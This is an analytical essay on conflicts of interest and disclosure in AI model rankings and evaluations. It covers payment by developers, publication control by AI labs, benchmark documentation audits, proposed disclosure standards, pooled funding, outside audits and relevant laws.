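Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers. After the change, Standard & Poor's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

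If bonds had simply become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen along with Standard & Poor's. The increase was also limited to bonds on which Standard & Poor's could expect higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the temptation to be generous was greatest. This is good evidence that payment raised the ratings, although closer contact with issuers may also have given Standard & Poor's new information.

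Bond ratings are an imperfect analogy for AI rankings, and some of the differences favour the AI evaluators. Analysts decide bond ratings, while most AI scores come from a fixed procedure, which leaves less room to adjust a single result. Bond issuers paid for the rating itself, whereas Arena and Artificial Analysis rank public models for free. A rating agency can also raise every customer's rating at once, which an AI evaluator can't do with places in a ranking. If most of the leading developers are customers, favours to them would largely cancel out, and developers that don't pay would be the most likely to lose out.

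Inflated AI rankings are harder to detect than inflated credit ratings. Investors eventually learn which bonds defaulted, so they can check whether an agency's ratings were too generous. No comparable event shows that a model should have ranked fourth instead of second, and a newer model has usually replaced it by the time users have formed a view.

### Could outsiders detect a paid-for advantage?

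The disputes over Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath produced no evidence that an evaluator had changed a score for payment. That offers some reassurance about crude favouritism but little about small advantages, which would be very hard to detect.

An evaluator's customers would probably rank higher than other developers even if the evaluator were fair, because rich companies build better models and can also afford more evaluations. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore wouldn't prove bias.

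A better method would copy the bond study and compare two evaluators' scores for the same models. Suppose that payment adds one point to a customer's score on the Intelligence Index, and that a second, unpaid evaluator uses the same scale but different questions. If each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, the difference between the two evaluators' scores for one model has a standard error of 2.1. With n models from customers and n from other developers, the standard error of the estimated advantage is

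2.1 × √(2 / n).

For a one-point advantage to be twice its standard error, n has to be about 36, so the study would need 72 models. In early November, only 15 of the models in Raschka's gallery had a version 5 score. The study would need even more models if the two evaluators' tests really differed, or if it included several models from the same developer, since they share a payer. A five-point advantage would be much easier to detect, perhaps with only a handful of models. Outsiders could therefore hope to detect a large favour, but not a small one that could still decide first place.

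They would also need to know who the customers are and when each began paying. The bond researchers had a public date for Standard & Poor's policy change. The equivalent date for Arena is September 2025, when it launched its paid service, but developers may have signed up at any time since then. Arena has also changed its scoring formula and its rules for sampling models, which could move scores for reasons unrelated to payment.

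There is also no obvious equivalent of Moody's. Yupp, which The Next Web describes as the only other startup that used crowds to choose between models, closed in March 2026. Artificial Analysis collects people's votes on images, video and speech, so researchers could compare the two companies' rankings in those areas. But it also sells to AI companies, and the comparison would not reveal a bias shared by both evaluators.

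The evaluators could answer the question much more easily, because they know who paid and when, and they have the unrounded results. An auditor with access to both could check whether scores, test choices or publication dates shifted after a developer became a customer.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

A developer can also influence an evaluator by controlling what information it can see. This matters less for public rankings, because anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. But safety evaluators who work inside a company need its permission to see unreleased models and internal records.

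In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, based on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

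The companies worried that evaluators who work inside one laboratory could carry trade secrets to another. The proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. But according to another of Reuters' sources, a company's most valuable secrets can be the same facts that an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

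Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to check and approve reports from newer evaluators until those evaluators are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

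The two sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit, would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first of these reports after the announcement. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important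 evidence it could and could not discuss.

That is much better than saying nothing, because readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind. They still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free computing credits. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has closer commercial ties to the company. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

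Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture may well meet that standard, since it could survive without Anthropic's money. But an unfavourable report could still harm its large business relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

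## What do evaluators disclose, and what should a standard require?

Outsiders could judge many of these conflicts if evaluators published more about their methods and customers. Two studies from 2026 measured how much benchmark authors and evaluators publish. Several organisations have also proposed disclosure standards, mostly for safety tests.

### What twelve benchmark papers left out

In May 2026 Moghadasi and Ghaderi published an audit of twelve well-known benchmark papers. They asked whether a reader could work out how the authors had run the test from only the paper and its public code. Eight papers introduced tests of agents, such as SWE-bench and WebArena. The other four introduced older tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming, such as MMLU. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five items.

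| Item | What a full mark required | Agent tests, average | Older tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact version of the test, the questions used and the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Software, prompt, tools, stopping rule and an exact copy of the computer environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | How the model produced its answers and how many attempts it had | 0.56 | 0.50 |
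| Cost | Tokens, dollars or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the computer environment. Several gave a version label for the environment, but its maintainers can later attach the same label to different software.

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, the harness item raises the agent average from 0.36 to 0.38, although they think it lowers the average. The agent papers fall behind mainly on cost and on identifying the exact version of the test.

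One person scored each paper once, and relied on the abstract and the code repository for two of them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say a second auditor could reasonably change two or three marks. Even if three half-point changes all favoured the agent papers, the gap between the two groups would only shrink from 0.28 to about 0.19. The result is fairly solid for these twelve papers, but they are too few to represent the field. The papers also show what authors disclosed when they introduced a test, which may differ from what a leaderboard discloses today.

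The audit found many omissions but no false statements. That is mildly reassuring, although an audit that doesn't rerun tests would miss a false but consistent account.

### What goes missing from published scores

In a much larger study, *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They built a public database that shows, beside each score, what information is missing.

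At least one of the basic settings needed to repeat a test was missing from 96.5% of the records. These settings were the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, plus the harness, plan and limits for tests of agents. The database had reports from both developers and outsiders for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of them on average.

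The benchmarks also had little documentation. The typical one had 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for, or about three of 28 items.

These figures probably overstate how much evaluators hide. The database collects many results automatically from leaderboards and testing software, so it may omit settings that an evaluator describes on a separate page, as Artificial Analysis does. The study is better evidence of what information stays with a score when other people copy it, which matters because many readers never open the methodology.

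In the database, a developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The database covers thousands of models, so the shares for leading models alone are probably higher.

A score from an outside evaluator may also be unconfirmed. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, so there was no second result to compare it with. When several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the researchers applied the 5% threshold to every test, regardless of how many questions it had.

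### Why do people use rankings they distrust?

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. All eight doubted that leaderboards were reliable, and seven knew that companies can tune models to fixed tests. The researchers still saw some use in rankings as a rough guide. One described a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

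The paradox is less striking than it sounds, because five of the eight researchers had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow their choices. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people. A sample of eight also can't show how common these habits are, especially among the companies that pay for rankings.

The interviews are more useful as a list of what readers want. Seven of the eight interviewees wanted to see costs, five wanted separate results for different tasks, and four wanted to know who votes in rankings like Arena's. Artificial Analysis already publishes costs and category scores. All eight preferred vote-based rankings to fixed tests, although five said people might manipulate the votes.

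### Which standards fit a public ranking?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, in July 2026. The network's ten member governments and institutions include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The guide covers automatically graded tests and leaves tests of agents to other documents, although it says many of its practices also apply to agent tests. It does not fit either ranking very well, because five of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, with 60% of the weight, use agents, and Arena relies on human voters.

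The guide also gives much more advice on what evaluators should record than on what they should publish, so an evaluator could follow most of it and still tell the public very little. For example, it says evaluators should keep full logs and document every change to a prompt. They should report the purpose of the test, the reasoning effort and the uncertainty.

One of the guide's rules would be hard to apply to small tests. Under this rule, an evaluator that adjusts prompts or settings should do so on one set of questions and report the score on another. The guide suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final score. That would leave only 8 to 12 of the 40 CritPt problems in the Intelligence Index for the score. If a model solved 72% of the problems it was scored on, the standard error could be as large as 13 to 16 points, compared with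 about 7 on all 40.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's companion piece, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, Canada's innovation ministry), suits public rankings better. In it, the institute asks all evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors who examine an AI company's safety and security from the inside. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Much of the proposal concerns access to confidential records, which a public ranking doesn't need, but its rules on money and influence would work for rankings too. Those rules overlap with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to the paper, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts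 of interest, including financial dependence.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has described how its member companies use outside assessments to confirm safety claims, test them with independent methods and add expertise. Its report is also about safety, so it gives little guidance on running a public ranking of models.

| Subject | International Network | ISED | Brundage and colleagues |
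|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Document what each test measures | Describe the type, language and date; keep a large share secret | Protect the criteria from gaming |
| Choice of questions | Document how the evaluator divided them between adjustment and scoring | Explain why they suit the purpose | Explain the scope of the audit |
| Settings | Record all of them; report reasoning effort | Publish the model version, settings and prompts | State the conditions under which the finding holds |
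| Grading | Check model judges against people | Publish the judge's version and prompt, and how far people checked it | Explain the reasoning behind the findings |
| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals | Give confidence intervals in almost every case | State how much assurance the audit provides |
| Funding | No rule | Disclose any relationship with the developer | Disclose financial ties; never link payment to results |
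| The tested company's right of review | No rule | No rule | Let the company correct facts, but not influence conclusions |

These are all recommendations, so an evaluator can ignore them. They agree most closely on settings and uncertainty. The Canadian piece is especially clear that an interval should show how a score might change with a different set of similar questions. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A rival that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

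The documents differ most on funding. The international guide has no rule about it, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often cap each client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its income from AI developers would need at least ten clients under a 10% cap and seven under a 15% cap. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few leading developers for this, so a higher cap might be necessary.

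### A one-page disclosure sheet

The first eight questions in the table below draw mainly on these documents' advice about methods. The tenth and twelfth follow their rules on money and influence. The ninth and eleventh come from disputes over Arena's private tests of unreleased models and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, issues that the standards barely address.

"Not found" means that the company's main methodology, policy and announcement pages do not appear to answer the question.

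| Question | Intelligence Index | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the score measure? | Disclosed: performance on nine tests, in English and mostly on text | Disclosed: which answers visitors prefer |
| 2. What is in the test, and what is secret? | Partly disclosed: describes each test, but does not list those behind the 60% private share | Partly disclosed: releases a fraction of its data |
| 3. How does the evaluator choose the questions or battles? | Partly disclosed: gives the filter for CritPt, but not the seven models it used | Partly disclosed: usually gives public models equal chances, with unspecified adjustments |
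| 4. How does it calculate the score? | Disclosed: formula and weights, with few reasons for the weights | Disclosed: ranking code |
| 5. Which model did it test, and how? | Disclosed: harness, limits, reasoning effort and fallback | Partly disclosed: model name, but not every setting |
| 6. Who or what grades the answers? | Disclosed: names the model judges | Disclosed: visitors, with published corrections for known biases |
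| 7. How large is the chance error? | Partly disclosed: intervals for some tests, but not for the total | Disclosed: intervals and shared ranks |
| 8. What has the evaluator corrected? | Partly disclosed: describes new versions, but not how many faulty questions it found | Disclosed: changelog since July 2025 |
| 9. How many private tests has each ranked developer had? | Not found | Not found |
| 10. Who pays for and owns the evaluator? | Partly disclosed: names backers and services, but not what each developer pays | Partly disclosed: main investors are public, but not what each developer pays |
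| 11. Who else has seen the questions? | Partly disclosed: names the tests' outside authors, but gives no full list of who has access | Partly disclosed: companies that run their own models see the requests they receive, but Arena does not say how many |
| 12. What can a ranked company change or stop? | Partly disclosed: may recommend a temperature setting; any right to see or delay a score not found | Disclosed: may withdraw an unreleased model, but cannot stop the test of a public one |

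Artificial Analysis and Arena both explain their calculations much better than their dealings with the developers they rank. Arena answers one of the last four questions, which concern those dealings, and Artificial Analysis fully answers none.

Another assessor might change a few of these marks. The sheet has no total because a good answer about the formula doesn't make up for a missing answer about money. Reuel and colleagues also avoid grades in their database and just show what is missing.

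Several gaps in disclosure would take almost no effort to fill. Artificial Analysis could add an uncertainty interval to each total score, name the seven models used for the CritPt filter and state how many private tests each developer has had. Arena could publish the number of private variants and again give exact sampling weights, as it did in May 2025. It would also need to state what it knows about who its voters are.

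### Would disclosure be too expensive?

Small evaluators may not have the staff or computing budget to do everything the standards recommend. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys reporting that auditors lack shared standards and tools and work mostly in well-funded settings. Heavy reporting requirements could drive out all but the few evaluators that can afford them, and some of those can afford them because developers are their customers.

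Most of the sheet is easy to fill in, because evaluators already know who pays them, which model they tested and how they calculated the score. Software can also collect much of the technical information. For each of two agent harnesses, Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote an addition of about 30 lines that saves a record of the settings after every run. They say leaderboard operators could ask for such a record with each score and show readers which parts are missing.

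A basic confidence interval doesn't require extra tests, because an evaluator can calculate it from the score and the number of questions.

Other recommendations do cost money. Running every task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and checking a model judge's decisions may require paid experts. A standard can therefore require evaluators to state what they did without requiring them to follow every recommendation. For example, stating that no person checked the judge's decisions is useful and costs nothing.

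France's AI evaluation institute gives similar advice to evaluators with limited resources, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It recommends that they first identify the decision the test should inform, start with small tests and state the limits clearly. Requirements could also increase with an evaluator's influence. The publisher of a ranking that thousands of companies consult should have to disclose more than a student releasing a first benchmark.

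### Would it help developers to game the tests?

Some disclosures would make a benchmark easier to game. The Canadian piece recommends that evaluators publish the version and prompt of any model they use as a judge. A developer could use the same judge to grade thousands of its model's answers and train the model on the ones with the highest scores. If the judge overrates long or confident answers, the model would learn to write them. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to protect their criteria against this kind of gaming.

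An evaluator could largely address both concerns by naming the judge and reporting how often it agrees with human experts, then releasing the full prompt and criteria after retiring the test. Readers would know how reliable the grading was, and until then developers would not have every detail they need to imitate it.

The Canadian piece also accepts that evaluators should keep a large share of their questions secret. It suggests sharing more with governments and oversight bodies than with the public.

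The risk of gaming doesn't justify keeping the other items on the sheet secret. A developer can't use a list of Arena's customers, the number of private variants or a confidence interval to train a model to score higher. Artificial Analysis and Arena may have commercial reasons to keep their customers' payments private, but doing so doesn't protect the test.

### Would it become a ritual?

An evaluator can complete a disclosure form correctly and still run a poor test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that a paper could get full marks in their audit even if it used the wrong benchmark or tested a contaminated model. The Canadian piece warns that rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming, and recommends flexible templates.

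Readers may also ignore what they learn. Lab Manager's *Study* describes an experiment in which some reviewers of scientific papers received statements about the authors' conflicts of interest. In that group, 78% said they had read and understood the statements, but the statements did not change their recommendations on whether to publish. Leslie John, who led the study, thought this was partly because nobody had told the reviewers how to correct for a conflict.

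John's explanation suggests that disclosures should give readers a number they can use, although peer reviewers are not buyers of AI models, and disclosure can also work by making an evaluator avoid conflicts that it would have to admit. For example, readers can work out how far to discount a score if they know that the developer tested 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, because luck alone would place the best of 27 equal variants about 22 points too high on Arena. They can't do this with a statement like "We have commercial relationships with some developers", or with Epoch AI's first footnote about FrontierMath, which thanked OpenAI for its "support".

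### Who should pay for the tests?

Disclosure can reveal an evaluator's financial dependence on a developer, but it doesn't remove it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a developer has usually invited or paid for outside evaluations, which lets it control the terms. (They work for organisations in the evaluation field, so they have an interest in how it develops.) Public rankings are less exposed to this problem because they need no invitation.

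Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This would keep companies from directly paying the evaluators that test them. Brundage and colleagues also saw an urgent need for alternatives to payment by the tested company, and wanted progress by the end of 2026.

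Whether a funding pool reduces a company's influence depends on the pool's rules. If six companies contributed equally and could leave at any time, each could threaten to withdraw a sixth of the fund, and would have more leverage than a customer who supplies a tenth of an evaluator's revenue. Compulsory contributions or multi-year commitments would remove most of that threat. The companies must also have no say in which evaluator receives the money.

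Contributors to even a well-designed pool would still share some interests. None would benefit from a test that made all leading models look unsafe or overpriced, and they might all prefer tests that suit large companies. Money from governments, foundations or the people who use rankings would help balance these shared interests.

A fund for safety assessments would also do little for public rankings unless it paid for them too. An evaluator could accept its grants and still sell private tests to the developers it ranks. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and services such as consulting, and a fund could make such a boundary a condition of its grants. Arena would probably refuse, because it makes its money by selling evaluations to developers. Pooled money is therefore more likely to help nonprofit and university rankings than to reform commercial ones.

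### Who should check the evaluators?

An outside audit can catch errors that disclosure can't, because an evaluator may sincerely report that its secret answers are correct when many are wrong. Auditing a ranking would also require far less access than auditing an AI company. Auditors could do most of the work with the questions, the unrounded results, a list of customers and the dates of private tests, and they would not need to see a developer's models or trade secrets.

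The hardest part is finding auditors who have enough expertise but no tie to a ranked developer or a competing evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for safety work, which could set standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. That board's record is mixed, because it has found problems but not prevented them. In a notice that Brundage and colleagues cite, the board reported that the share of audits with deficiencies had risen to 40% in 2022.

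Creating a similar body for a few AI rankings would be excessive. A government institute or university group could begin with a random sample of questions from one widely used private test. The Canadian piece suggests that members of the international network could also keep their own secret test sets to check whether a model does worse on questions its developer can't have seen. Government auditors may have political interests in the result, as CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models show, so having auditors from more than one country would help.

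### Should evaluators have to publish every result?

A rule that every result must appear would stop a developer from choosing its luckiest one, and it would let readers correct for luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants on Arena, each with 1,000 votes and a standard error of 11 points, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The real share of that variation is

(15² − 11²) / 15² = 0.46.

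The winner would lead the average variant by about 30 points, 14 from a real difference and 16 from luck. Nobody outside Arena and the developer could calculate this without the other 26 scores.

Developers might respond by testing unreleased models with their own human raters. That would still solve the problem of luck, because a variant that did well by chance with the company's raters would have no advantage when Arena's visitors began to vote. But Arena would lose some of its income, and developers would lose a useful way of comparing candidates before launch. Publishing the scores only after the winning model's release, without describing the other variants, would protect most of the developers' secrets.

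The rule could be even more useful for tests with fixed questions than for Arena, where new votes can correct a lucky score. If Artificial Analysis used the same 40 CritPt problems in private tests and in its public index, a variant that happened to suit those problems would keep its advantage after release. A disclosure sheet should show whether the company uses the same questions for both.

An evaluator can also preregister a test, which means settling its aims and methods before collecting data. The International Network describes this as best practice. Reuel and colleagues' database contained no preregistration link for any of its 635 benchmarks. For a ranking, a short public notice of the planned tests, weights and release date would be enough.

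Publishing every result is the easiest of the three remedies to introduce, since Arena and Artificial Analysis could change their own terms at any time. A limited audit of secret questions would need an evaluator's cooperation and some money. Pooled funding will probably take the longest, since competing companies would have to agree on contributions and give up control.

### Does any law require disclosure?

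Recent American laws on independent evaluation do not appear to regulate public rankings. Kalkar and colleagues list the main ones:

- California's SB 813 lets organisations obtain official status as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer has to hire one.
- California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.
- Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to have annual outside audits of catastrophic risks from 2028.
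- Connecticut will select up to five organisations for a trial of independent verification, and Virginia is studying the idea.

AB 1405 could affect commercial evaluators most. If its definition of an auditor covers companies that privately test models for developers, some of these evaluators may have to register. Registration would not necessarily require them to reveal their customers or explain their public rankings.

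Proposals in Congress also concentrate on catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require licensed outside organisations to assess large developers every six months. In such an assessment, the organisation checks whether a particular system meets a set of requirements, while a ranking compares many systems that may all be legal and safe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets quality requirements for model evaluations, but is addressed to developers.

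Ordinary laws against fraud and misleading advertising presumably apply to evaluators. They might help if an evaluator secretly sold first place in its ranking, but they are unlikely to require evaluators to publish confidence intervals.

Buyers could act sooner than lawmakers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require safety audits when they buy AI systems. Governments and large companies could likewise disregard rankings from any evaluator that hasn't completed a disclosure sheet. Artificial Analysis's enterprise subscribers could ask the company for one when they renew.
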